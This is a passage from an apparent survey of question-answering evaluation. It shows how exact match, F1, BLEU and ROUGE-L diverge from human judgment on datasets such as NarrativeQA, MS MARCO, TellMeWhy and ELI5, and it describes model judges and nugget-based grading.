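Exact match and F1 are still common. Li and colleagues looked at 11 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and 10 of them used one or both. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) uses exact match as its main score on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, while *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) has GPT-5-mini judge the HotpotQA answers. A script that calculates exact match and F1 costs little to run and gives repeatable results. Scores from a judge model can't be reproduced if the company behind it changes or withdraws it, so it is useful to report both kinds of score. Sok and colleagues relied on a judge but also recalculated their main results with exact match and F1, and found that the first-token hint still helped every model.

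Scores are repeatable only if everyone uses the same script. Farea and Emmert-Streib found three different formulas under the name "exact match". One compares the cleaned-up text, another requires the right start and end positions, and the third gives half a point if only one of those positions is right. On the same answers, the results differed by about as much as the improvements that papers report.

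A score that is too low can still help in choosing between systems if it ranks them correctly. Exact match and F1 both ranked BiDAF, XLNet and Luke in the same order as people did, though people found almost no difference between the last two. Leaving InstructGPT out of the results of Kamalloo and colleagues also improves the agreement. Recalculating from their table with only the ten systems that searched Wikipedia raises the rank correlation with people from 0.23 to 0.66 for exact match, and from 0.37 to 0.84 for F1. All ten gave short answers, so the scoring affected them more or less equally.

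Loosening the rule to accept any answer that contains a reference can help with longer answers. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked the answers of five systems by hand and applied this looser rule to the four that were language models. In their table, the resulting ranking is identical to the human one on TriviaQA and swaps only one neighboring pair on Natural Questions, which doesn't really support their claim that the rankings differ significantly. On Bing Chat's long answers, the looser rule agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a judge based on GPT-3.5.

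Different span benchmarks also tend to rank methods alike. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on several datasets and compared their exact match scores. The rank correlation between SQuAD and HotpotQA was 0.92, so improvements on SQuAD did not come only from learning its quirks. However, Liu and colleagues used exact match for every benchmark and did not compare the rankings with human judgments. They also built artificial benchmarks, without any natural language, that ranked the methods in much the same way, so a consistent ranking is weak evidence that a benchmark measures understanding.

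Word overlap can work well even for questions about causes, as long as the answers are very short. On ROPES, where BEM did so badly, Li and colleagues labeled 1,688 answers by hand. F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed with their labels on 96% of the answers, and exact match wrongly rejected only 102, or 6%. One of the questions is whether there will be more or less blue ice at a glacier than at a frozen lake, and the reference answer is "more". Working this out takes some causal reasoning, but a system that can't do that reasoning can still guess the right word half the time.

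## NarrativeQA and MS MARCO: free wording, but still short answers

A benchmark can include more how and why questions by having people write the reference answers instead of highlighting them. NarrativeQA and MS MARCO both did this, but they still scored systems by the words their answers shared with a reference.

### Plot summaries and search queries

For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues wanted questions that a system couldn't answer from a single sentence. They collected 1,567 books and film scripts, matched each with its plot summary from Wikipedia, and gave crowdworkers only the summary. They asked the workers to write questions about characters, events and why things happened, as if testing students who had read the whole story. The workers wrote the answers in their own words, and the website blocked copying. Other workers then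 wrote a second reference answer to each question. A system receives either the summary (about 650 words) or the full text (about 60,000 words).

In NarrativeQA, 9.8% of the 46,765 questions begin with "why", seven times the share in SQuAD 2.0. Another 10.7% begin with "how", including 1.8% that begin with "how many" or "how much". Some of the other "how" questions don't ask for an explanation either. For example, the first question shown in the paper, about *Ghostbusters II*, is "How is Oscar related to Dana?", and the answer is "her son".

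NarrativeQA's answers average 4.7 words, only slightly more than SQuAD's 3.2. Workers could answer with single words or short phrases, and were told to leave out unnecessary information. Although copying was blocked, 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary. Many of these are probably names, which can't be paraphrased.

Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) took the questions for *MS MARCO* from Bing's search logs, so nobody had written them to suit a passage. For each question, an editor read about ten passages from the search results and wrote an answer using only the information in them. Fan and colleagues found that the answers average 13.8 words, and that "why" and "how" account for 1.7% and 16.8% of the questions. The "how" figure again includes questions about quantities, which may be a large part of it, since a classifier labeled 26% of all MS MARCO questions as numeric.

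One search query, "tablespoon in cup", was shorthand for a "how many" question. The first editor answered "16", and a second editor rewrote this as "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." The rewritten answer is seven times as long but contains no more information. Fan and colleagues' average of 13.8 words probably describes full sentences like this one, because they list 183,000 question-answer pairs, which matches the number of rewritten answers. The first editors were free to copy from the passages, so second editors also rewrote answers that stayed too close to a passage.

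### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

Both datasets use BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation, and ROUGE-L, which is common in research on summaries.

BLEU is based on precision. Let $p_n$ be the share of the $n$-word sequences in a system's answer that also occur in a reference. BLEU-1 is $p_1$, the share of single words. BLEU-4 combines sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

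Both versions also have a penalty for answers shorter than the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the system's answer has $m$ and the reference has $r$, then in its simplest version

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+r}.$$

This is the formula for token F1, except that shared words count only if they come in the same order.

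A question about Christopher Marlowe's play *The Jew of Malta* shows what these measures reward. In the summary, Barabas uses the beauty of his daughter, Abigail, to turn Lodowick and Mathias against each other. The question is "Why did Lodowick and Mathias fight?", and the reference answer is "Over the affection of Abigail". The second answer below is real, and human raters gave it 5 out of 5. The other two are invented for comparison.

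| Answer | Correct? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the affection of Barabas | No | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| They fight over Barabas's daughter | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Barabas used his daughter's beauty to turn them against each other | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares four of its five words with the reference, in the same order. The correct answer in new words shares only "over". The third answer is arguably the best explanation, because it identifies who caused the quarrel and how, but it shares no words with the reference. NarrativeQA's second reference answer might raise some of these scores, but only if its writer chose the same words.

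Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L takes word order into account, which can help. "Famine caused drought" gets full F1 against the reference "drought caused famine", but its ROUGE-L is only 0.33 because their longest common subsequence is one word. However, the correct answer "famine was caused by drought" has an even lower ROUGE-L of 0.25.

### Copied answers still score well

Under this scoring, systems that copied spans remained competitive on both datasets. The best neural network that Kočiský and colleagues tested on NarrativeQA's summaries selected a span. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes a later system that also turned the task into span selection. Its developers used ROUGE-L to find the span of the summary most similar to each human answer, then trained the system to pick that span.

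Kočiský and colleagues also measured how well copying could do by giving a program the reference answer and having it choose the most similar span of the same length. Its ROUGE-L was 59.9. The second human answer to each question, scored against the first, got 57.0. The comparison slightly favors the program, because its spans were scored against both references. Still, if people score only 57 out of 100 on questions about a one-page summary, the measure mostly reflects differences in wording.

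On MS MARCO, Weissenborn and colleagues submitted spans copied by their simple SQuAD system in place of written answers. These had a ROUGE score of 33.7, compared with 40.7 for the best single system on the leaderboard. Bajaj and colleagues found that returning the whole passage most similar to the reference scored 0.35, while a network that generated its own answers scored 0.12. BiDAF, the span-selecting network from the TriviaQA tests, did worse once the references were rewritten as full sentences, with a ROUGE-L of 0.27 on the original dataset and 0.17 on the full-sentence task.

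Systems overtook the human baseline on an early version of MS MARCO in about 15 months. For a later version's baseline, Bajaj and colleagues had five editors answer each question and kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L. Even these answers scored only 0.63 on the full-sentence task, so a system could beat the human score by matching the editors' style more closely than other editors do.

### Correlations with human judgment

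Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues tested how well such scores agree with human ratings in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019). They trained systems on three datasets, NarrativeQA, MCScript and ROPES, and discarded every answer that exactly matched a reference. Two of the researchers rated the remaining answers from 1 to 5. For NarrativeQA and MCScript, they tested BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also counts synonyms and words with the same stem. MCScript is a multiple-choice dataset about everyday activities, and they made it free-answer by using the correct option as the reference. They tested F1 only on ROPES, where the answers are spans.

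| Measure | Rank correlation, NarrativeQA | Rank correlation, MCScript |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 |

All four measures did worse on MCScript, whose answers share fewer words with the passage. For example, its reference answer to "Why did they throw away the old batteries?" is "They were no longer useful", but someone could just as well answer that the batteries were dead. NarrativeQA had similar failures. When a system answered "two men" and the reference was "drug dealers", ROUGE-L and METEOR both gave the answer 0, but the raters gave it full marks because the summary describes the two men as drug dealers.

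On ROPES, the correlation for F1 was 0.59. For a question about which of two exercise tips would not build muscle, the system answered "tip A" instead of "tip B". The paper reports an F1 of 0.66 for this wrong answer. The script deletes "A" as an article, as it does in "vitamin A", and without that deletion the F1 would be 0.50. The correlation can't be compared directly with the 96% agreement that Li and colleagues found on the same dataset, because Chen and colleagues had removed the exact matches, which are the easy cases.

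The fairly high correlations on NarrativeQA may not apply to current systems. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, point out that the answers came from an older system that could copy words from the summary. They cleaned up part of NarrativeQA, had seven language models answer questions about whole books, and rated the answers by hand. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the models with the human ranking. Tau was 0.06 for F1 and ROUGE-L, 0.44 for METEOR, and 0.69 for Prometheus 2, a small language model used as a judge, which could also read the plot summary. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only seven models, but ROUGE-L ranked NExtLong-8B first while Prometheus 2 ranked it last.

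Recent papers still use the old measures. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) scores NarrativeQA by F1 and notes that "Fifty years" gets 0.5 if the reference is "50 years". *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) uses ROUGE-L.

### MOCHA, a dataset for training scorers

The four researchers behind the 2019 comparison then tried to build a better scorer. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) contains 40,000 answers that people scored from 1 to 5. The questions come from six datasets, including NarrativeQA and MCScript. Most of the answers came from language models and other systems, or from translating a reference answer into another language and back.

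The researchers used these scores to train LERC, a version of the language model BERT that takes the passage, the question, the reference answer and the system's answer as input and predicts the human score. To see how it would do on a new benchmark, they tested it on each dataset after training it on the other five.

They also wrote 200 minimal pairs, each with a better and a worse answer in similar wording. In one passage, Taylor gives Kendall a raise and a promotion, and the question is how you would describe Taylor. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is right and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is wrong. A scorer passes if it gives the better answer a higher score, so guessing would succeed half the time.

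| Scorer | Correlation, NarrativeQA | Correlation, MCScript | Average, six datasets | Minimal pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 53.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 54.0 |
| METEOR | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 58.0 |
| LERC | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 80.3 |

(The paper's printed averages for ROUGE-L and METEOR on the minimal pairs don't match its own results for the separate datasets, so the figures here are recalculated.)

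BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L did little better than guessing on the minimal pairs, partly because the pairs were designed so that both answers share about the same number of words with the reference. But these measures still can't reliably detect mistakes about who did what to whom, which matter a great deal in explanations.

LERC was much better, but it made some odd mistakes. It scored "kind" 4.32 out of 5 against the reference "mean", but scored "She was an escort" only 1.06 against "Prostitution". It also seems to have made little use of the passage. On the development data, a version given only the reference and the answer had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the full version. LERC therefore mostly measures whether two answers mean the same thing, so a correct reason that the reference doesn't mention, such as Barabas's scheme, could still get a low score.

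Chen and colleagues blamed poor scoring methods for the small number of free-answer datasets. They had to convert three multiple-choice datasets to get enough material for MOCHA. If they are right, word-overlap scoring affected which questions researchers asked as well as how they marked the answers.

### TellMeWhy and human grading

Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) built *TellMeWhy*, a dataset made up entirely of why questions, and had people grade the answers. They took five-sentence stories about everyday life and used a program to turn statements about what characters did into questions. For example, "Cam ordered a pizza" becomes "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Three people answered each of the 30,519 questions in their own words.

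For 28.8% of the questions, at least two of the three people said that the story didn't state the answer. The story about Cam mentions an uncut pizza and a missing pizza cutter but doesn't explain why Cam ordered the pizza. One person used common sense to answer "Cam was hungry". Questions about the first action in a story had no stated answer 55% of the time, because nothing had happened yet to explain it. SQuAD 2.0 would count questions without a stated answer as unanswerable.

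The three answers to a question shared only about a quarter of their words on average, so a single reference would be a poor guide to what counts as correct. Lal and colleagues therefore set aside 464 questions for human grading. Three raters read the story, the question and one answer, but no reference answer. They used five-point scales to judge whether the answer was grammatical and whether it was valid and made sense with the story. By majority vote, they accepted 95% of the human-written answers.

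The two best models, T5 and UnifiedQA, wrote mostly grammatical answers, but the raters found far fewer of them valid, especially when the story didn't state the reason. Both models copied heavily from the story. In 59% of T5's answers, over 90% of the words came from it, compared with 35% of the human answers. These models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The findings about scoring are more likely to last. BLEU and the other automatic measures correlated only weakly with the validity ratings, and using three references instead of one helped only slightly.

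Human graders can accept any number of good reasons, but an answer here only had to be a plausible reason that fitted the story, so a system could do quite well with stock motives such as hunger. The program also produced questions only about what characters did, and the answer to such a question is usually a motive rather than a mechanism.

### Which restrictions remained

The table compares the three datasets on SQuAD's four restrictions.

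| Dataset | Answer must be in the text | Answer must be one span | Answers are short | Scored by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Yes for summaries, less so for full stories | No | Yes, 4.7 words | Yes |
| MS MARCO | Yes, in one or more passages | No | About a sentence, 13.8 words | Yes |
| TellMeWhy | No | No | Yes, 7.6 words | No, people grade validity |

NarrativeQA and MS MARCO do not require an answer to be a span of the passage, but their scoring still favors answers that use the reference's words. TellMeWhy restricts only length. Its answers are about seven or eight words long, which is enough to state a motive but rarely enough to explain a mechanism, such as why large raindrops fall while the cloud stays up.

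## ELI5: paragraph-length explanations scored by word overlap

ELI5 also lifts the limit on length. Its reference answers average about 130 words and need not be copied from a text, and most of its questions begin with "why" or "how". It keeps only one of SQuAD's four restrictions, scoring by shared words, so it gives a good idea of how much harm that restriction does by itself.

Fan and colleagues collected posts up to July 2018 from the Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old. They kept a question if it had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one reply that met the same threshold, which left 272,000 questions. They scored systems against a single reference answer, the reply with the most votes, although 63% of the questions had a second reply that met the threshold.

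One question is why Oreos soften when they go stale while bread hardens. According to the reply, an Oreo is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while bread is moister and loses it. The person asking explicitly states what van Fraassen calls the contrast class, and the reply explains both cases with one mechanism.

Upvotes don't guarantee an answer, though. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the replies and judged that 94.5% fully answered the question. One of the others was a reply to someone who wondered what a trip through Jupiter would be like, and it recommends a chapter of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*. An answer that describes the inside of Jupiter will share few words with that reply, so it will score low.

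To give systems source text for their answers, the team searched a large archive of web pages and took the 100 most relevant pages for each question. These pages totaled a few hundred thousand words, far too many for the models of 2019 to process. A program therefore picked out 15 short passages that resembled the question and joined them into a "support document" of 858 words on average.

### How jellyfish manage without a brain

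One ELI5 question is "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" Its support document mentions primitive nerve cells that sense light and touch, then neurons that send signals around the body, then nerve rings. A good answer has to point out that jellyfish do have nerves, and then explain how sensing leads to signals and how signals lead to movement. Fan and colleagues say that no single sentence or phrase in the sources contains the full answer to an ELI5 question.

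The human reference answer is 327 words long. It mentions that jellyfish have a rough nervous system and innate behaviors, but also that they live short lives and are over 95% water. A system that repeats the last two facts scores higher, even though they hardly explain how the animal functions.

Several copied sentences can answer the jellyfish question fairly well. Fan and colleagues adapted BiDAF, the span-selecting network from the SQuAD and TriviaQA tests, to pick out five sentences. The sentences it picked described a loose ring of neurons around the rim of the bell, and a nervous system that detects smells and light and coordinates the body's responses. Their best system that wrote its own text generated an answer saying that jellyfish "know how to swim" and that each neuron "just has a different set of nerves". The copied answer is clearly better. In this case, the obstacle is the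 limit to one short span, and copying itself does little harm.

### Could copied sentences explain the rest?

Fan and colleagues judged that the support document contained the complete answer for 65% of the 500 questions, and something relevant for 92%. So a system could answer about two-thirds of the questions by selecting and arranging the right passages. The scores seem to suggest otherwise. ROUGE-1 in the table is like ROUGE-L but ignores word order.

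| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The whole support document | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Sentences picked by BiDAF | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Sentences from the support document, picked with sight of the reference | 27.4 | 19.9 |
| Best system that wrote its own text | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Sentences from all 100 web pages, picked with sight of the reference | 54.8 | 40.3 |

A program with access to the reference answer, which chose up to ten sentences to match it, scored 27.4 for word overlap. A system that wrote its own text without access to the reference scored 28.9. These scores don't prove that copying can't produce these explanations.

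But the last row undermines this. The same method scores twice as high, 54.8, when it can choose from all the web pages, so the 27.4 mostly reflects how much text it had to choose from. The writing system also had an advantage in style, because it had learned from thousands of Reddit replies, and the web pages are not written like Reddit. Fan and colleagues concede that ROUGE "cannot rate an abstractive system against an extractive one", where an abstractive system is one that writes its own text. The 54.8 is also weak evidence for copying, because a program with a few hundred thousand words to choose from can find sentences that share many words with the reference without together explaining anything.

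When the researchers checked a sample of answers against the support documents, 40% of the copied answers were fully accurate, compared with 19% of the best writing system's. But the written answers were more often relevant, by 84% to 68%, and crowdworkers preferred them in 57% of comparisons. One written answer about how a dehumidifier works says "When the air is warm, it cools down", and that cold air warms up. Crowdworkers preferred the human answer to each system's answer at least 85.5% of the time.

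### ELI5 on Wikipedia

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) combines ELI5, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and eight other datasets in a single benchmark, with one copy of Wikipedia as the source for all of them. Systems have to find the pages that support their answers. For ELI5, crowdworkers looked at four passages per question and marked those with enough evidence to answer it.

Petroni and colleagues had difficulty finding Wikipedia pages that supported the answers, and found evidence for 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions. Agreement between the crowdworkers was 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.3 for the fact questions in Natural Questions. It is much harder to tell which page supports an explanation than which page contains a date, and the researchers note that Wikipedia can't always support an explanation.

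Each answer a system gives gets a ROUGE-L score. The leaderboard ranks systems by a combined score, in which an answer's score is its ROUGE-L if the system's top page is one that the crowdworkers marked, and 0 otherwise.

In the first results on ELI5, systems that used search surprisingly scored lower than one that didn't. BART, a language model that answered without any documents, had a ROUGE-L of 20.6. Adding a search system to BART lowered the score to 17.4, and RAG, which also searches Wikipedia, scored 14.1. On TriviaQA, search had raised exact match from 32 for BART alone to 59 for BART with search and 71 for RAG. Either these systems couldn't use documents to explain things, or they could and ROUGE-L didn't reflect it.

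### First place with random documents

The system in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) took first place on the ELI5 leaderboard. One part found seven Wikipedia passages for each question. The other part, which wrote the answer, was first trained to predict the next word in about 28,000 books published before 1919. The system's ROUGE-L score on the test set was 23.2. *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021) reports its combined score as 2.36, compared with 1.9 for the previous leader.

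The system's answers are fluent but often silly. Its answer to why almost all boats are white starts sensibly, with paint that is cheap and easy to clean, but then adds that many boats have "an air-breathing function" that is handy for pirates. Near the end, it includes "Edit: I forgot to mention", which is how Reddit users mark a correction to their own posts. Its explanation of the trails behind jets attributes them to changes in air pressure and never mentions the engines, although the trails are mostly water vapor from the exhaust that has frozen in the cold air.

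Krishna and colleagues then tested whether the system used the passages it found. When they replaced those passages with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L on the validation questions fell from 24.42 to 24.20. Human volunteers also showed little preference. They chose the answers written with retrieved passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest a tie. When the system was set to vary its word choice more, they slightly preferred the answers written with random passages. Even on questions where the system had found a page that the crowdworkers marked, answers written with random passages scored 23.91 and those written with retrieved passages scored 23.74.

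So the system was more or less ignoring its sources. The leaderboard couldn't reveal this because its combined score checks whether a system found the right page, but not whether the answer draws on it. Someone could do well by submitting one system's pages with another system's answers. Krishna and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem for short answers, such as spans, because the right page often contains them word for word.

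The system may have managed without documents partly because it had seen most of the questions before. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked crowdworkers to compare them. At least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing test questions that shared few distinctive words with any training question. But that filter, like F1, counts shared words, so a paraphrase can get past it just as a paraphrased answer can lose marks under F1.

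Yet the overlap made almost no difference to the score. ROUGE-L was 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in training and 24.8 on those without, though only 53 questions were in the second group. One would expect a system to explain things better after reading a good explanation. Perhaps this system didn't improve, or perhaps ROUGE-L doesn't measure the quality of an explanation.

### ROUGE-L for answers that aren't answers

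To test whether ROUGE-L scores reflect answer quality, Krishna and colleagues calculated them for some answers that nobody would accept and for human answers that should be hard to beat. The last three rows show only validation scores because the test set's reference answers are secret.

| Answer | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
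| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART with search | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| The leaderboard winner | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 | – |
| Best-matching pair of human answers | 26.2 | – |
| Best match among answers to seven similar training questions | 28.5 | – |

Repeating the question five times scores higher than both of the older search systems on the validation set. A random answer to another question narrowly beats RAG. Roy slightly overstates the result in saying that such answers beat both systems, because BART with search still scores higher on the test set, though it leads question repetition by only half a point.

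The longest human answer scored three ROUGE-L points lower than the leaderboard winner, though readers judged it better. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers the two answers side by side. The volunteers preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%, and chose it as more factually correct and sensible by 76% to 2%.

The score of 21.2 may somewhat understate human performance, because Reddit users can read the earlier replies before they write and may deliberately say something different. This is a problem for any score based on similarity, since a second explanation is usually worth posting for the ways it differs from the first.

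### Why any two long texts overlap

Around ten very common words, such as "the", "of", "and" and "to", make up about a quarter of ordinary English text. Two answers of 130 words each will therefore contain about 32 of these words apiece, whatever they are about. If 26 of them match, ROUGE-1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 26}{130 + 130} = 0.20,$$

or 20 out of 100, before the two texts have agreed about anything. ROUGE-L is lower because the matches have to come in the same order, but words this common recur so often that many of them still line up. A score of 16.2 for a random answer is about what one would expect.

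Two good explanations of the same thing may share few words. Suppose the reference answer to why clouds stay up contains the sentence "The drops in a cloud are so small that the air can hold them up." Another writer might say "Drag slows tiny droplets almost to a standstill, and a light updraft carries them." The two sentences share only "a" and "them", so ROUGE-L is 4/29, or 0.14. "The coins in a jar are so dirty that the bank can turn them away" scores 0.60 because it shares nine words with the reference in the same order, though none of the nine has anything to do with clouds. I wrote the coin sentence to copy the reference's grammar, and real off-topic answers won't match nearly so well.

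Length also works in opposite directions for short and long references. Once an answer contains every word of a short reference, further words only lower its score, but a long reference nearly always has unmatched words left. Take an answer of $m$ words that shares $s$ of them with a reference of $r$ words, and add $k$ more words, of which a fraction $q$ match. The score becomes

$$\frac{2(s + qk)}{m + r + k},$$

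which is higher than before whenever $q$ is greater than $s/(m+r)$, or half the old score. At a score of 0.24, padding pays as long as more than 12% of the new words find a match, and common words can easily manage that until the reference runs out of them.

Krishna and colleagues saw this pattern when they cut their system's answers short. The first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4, already more than RAG. The first half scored 23.4 and the whole answer 24.4. Repeating the first tenth until it was as long as the full answer raised its score only to 18.2, so extra words must be new to raise the score much. The researchers suspect length explains part of their lead, because their answers averaged 187 words, while those in a public demonstration of a BART system averaged 59.

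In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on three other datasets, where ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer. The formula allows both results, because the effect of added length depends on how much of the reference is still unmatched.

### Where ROUGE-L does work

Lin introduced ROUGE-L in *ROUGE* (2004) to score summaries, not explanations. It worked well for 100-word summaries of a single news article, where its correlation with human ratings was between 0.83 and 0.99. Two summaries of the same article have to mention the same people and events, so word overlap is informative. For summaries of several articles, where the writer has more choice about what to include, the correlation was only 0.49 to 0.65, though Lin thought small samples might be part of the reason. Someone explaining what causes traffic has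 far more choice, and may use an analogy that no other writer would think of.

Xian and colleagues found results that fit this account when they had people rate long answers by seven language models. The correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings was 0.56 on fact questions about Wikipedia pages, but −0.08 on open questions from Yahoo Answers. In the Yahoo set, 57% of the answers were to questions asking for a reason or instructions. Word overlap can therefore score long answers with some success if the question determines most of what the answer has to contain, but explanatory questions usually don't.

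### The trouble with human graders

Krishna and colleagues concluded that long answers need human graders, but their own graders found the work hard. Most of the 20 volunteer graders were computer science students, and they had to judge answers about history, politics and biology. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. The hardest answers to judge were those that were partly right and then contradicted themselves.

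Experts do better than crowdworkers, but they are slow and don't always agree. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 written justifications, compared with 20 of 50 for the crowdworkers in an earlier study. Two specialists judging the same question chose the same answer about 80% of the time.

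One of the questions was why people go bald on the top of the head and not on the sides. The first answer was that the follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone, with a doubtful point about sunlight added. The second was a theory about tension in the scalp as the skull grows. The expert preferred the first because it gave more causes, and complained that both had left out genetics. But saying that baldness is genetic doesn't by itself explain why the sides are spared, so even a specialist can lose track of the contrast class in a question.

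The human answers in this study also came from Reddit. The experts preferred answers by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, 61.8% of the time overall, 90% of the time in economics and law, and 24% of the time in history. So the 2019 finding that people nearly always prefer the human answer was out of date within four years. A Reddit reply is also no longer a good standard for measuring systems, because an answer that improves on the reply may well resemble it less.

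Xu and colleagues then checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. It matched the experts' choice 58% of the time, while choosing the longer answer matched it 68% of the time. On the pairs from Krishna and colleagues that set a human answer against a system's, ROUGE matched people's preference 43% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. *LFQA-E*, a newer test by Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024; a different Fan), uses recent ELI5 questions and allows ties. ROUGE matched the experts' verdicts 55.5% of the time, and other human graders matched them 73.3% of the time.

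### Proposed repairs

Krishna and colleagues suggest that anyone who builds a system with document search should also report its results with random documents. This takes little effort and would have exposed the problem at once, provided that people also compare the answers themselves. With ROUGE-L alone, a difference of 0.2 could just mean that the score doesn't capture whatever the documents added.

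To reduce repeated questions, they propose keeping whole topics, such as sports, out of the training set, or searching for paraphrases and having people confirm them. They suggest scoring answers sentence by sentence, with penalties for repetition and for very short answers, or training models to compare meanings and check facts. Sentence-by-sentence scoring would probably catch the pirates in the answer about boats, but it would help less with an explanation in which every sentence is true but the steps don't connect.

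They also want simpler tasks for human graders. One idea is to reveal a text one sentence at a time and see how long it takes a reader to notice that a machine wrote it. Another is to let people use a system for some real purpose and see how well it works. The first tests whether a text sounds human, and readers might have got through much of the answer about boats, with its "Edit", before noticing that a machine wrote it.

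Word overlap remains in use despite these criticisms. Xian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most studies of long answers still relied on measures such as ROUGE and exact match. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes KILT as a benchmark but warns that ROUGE is of limited use because there is often no single right answer to compare with.

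## Grading explanations with fact lists, rubrics and model judges

Graders can check what an answer means instead of counting the words it shares with a reference answer. They can look for particular facts, apply a list of criteria written for the question, or judge the answer as a whole. Language models now do much of this grading. The three methods differ in how well they catch an explanation that is wrong even though its facts are right.

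Take the question "Why does ice float?" and two invented answers. The sound answer is:

> Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, so ice is less dense than liquid water. A block of ice therefore displaces its own weight of water before it is fully submerged, and it floats.

The reversed answer is:

> Ice floats at the surface, where the water hardly presses on it. Its molecules can therefore spread out into an open lattice held together by hydrogen bonds, which makes ice less dense than liquid water.

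Both answers contain the facts that ice is less dense than water and that hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice. But the reversed answer wrongly gives floating as the cause of the low density. Ice held at the bottom of a glass is still less dense than the water around it, so it rises when released.

### Lists of facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, began grading answers against lists of facts in 2003. An assessor reads documents about the question and lists "nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor marks the nuggets that a good answer must contain as vital, then checks each system's answer for all the nuggets on the list. An answer can express a nugget in any words.

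Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe an automated version, for which *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) gave the first results. Systems in that evaluation searched 113 million web passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words to questions from Bing's logs. The grading has four steps, and the language model GPT-4o can do the first three:

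1. Go through the relevant passages and build a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long.
2. Label each nugget "vital" or "okay" (useful but not essential), and keep the top 20.
3. For each answer, decide whether it fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support each nugget.
4. Divide the number of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports by the total number of vital nuggets.

One of the questions was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". A system answered that they captured people inland and sold them to European traders on the coast, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade. The paper shows four of the vital nuggets for this question. The answer fully supported two of them, that African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that their involvement was crucial for the scale of the trade. It partly supported a third, about exchanging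 slaves for firearms, and didn't mention the fourth, about wars to capture more slaves. Counting only full support, its score on these four nuggets is 2/4, or 0.50.

The nugget about the scale of the trade is a causal claim, so a fact list can test an explanatory link if somebody includes that link as one of the facts. Suppose the list for the ice question has two vital nuggets, "ice is less dense than liquid water" and "hydrogen bonds hold ice in an open lattice". Both answers score 2/2. With a third nugget, "ice floats because it is less dense than water", the sound answer scores 3/3 and the reversed answer scores 2/3.

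An answer that gives only the two facts would also score 2/3, though, because the formula penalizes missing facts but not false claims. Pradeep and colleagues stress that their score measures only recall. A system can also raise its score by adding facts up to the word limit, whether or not they help explain anything.

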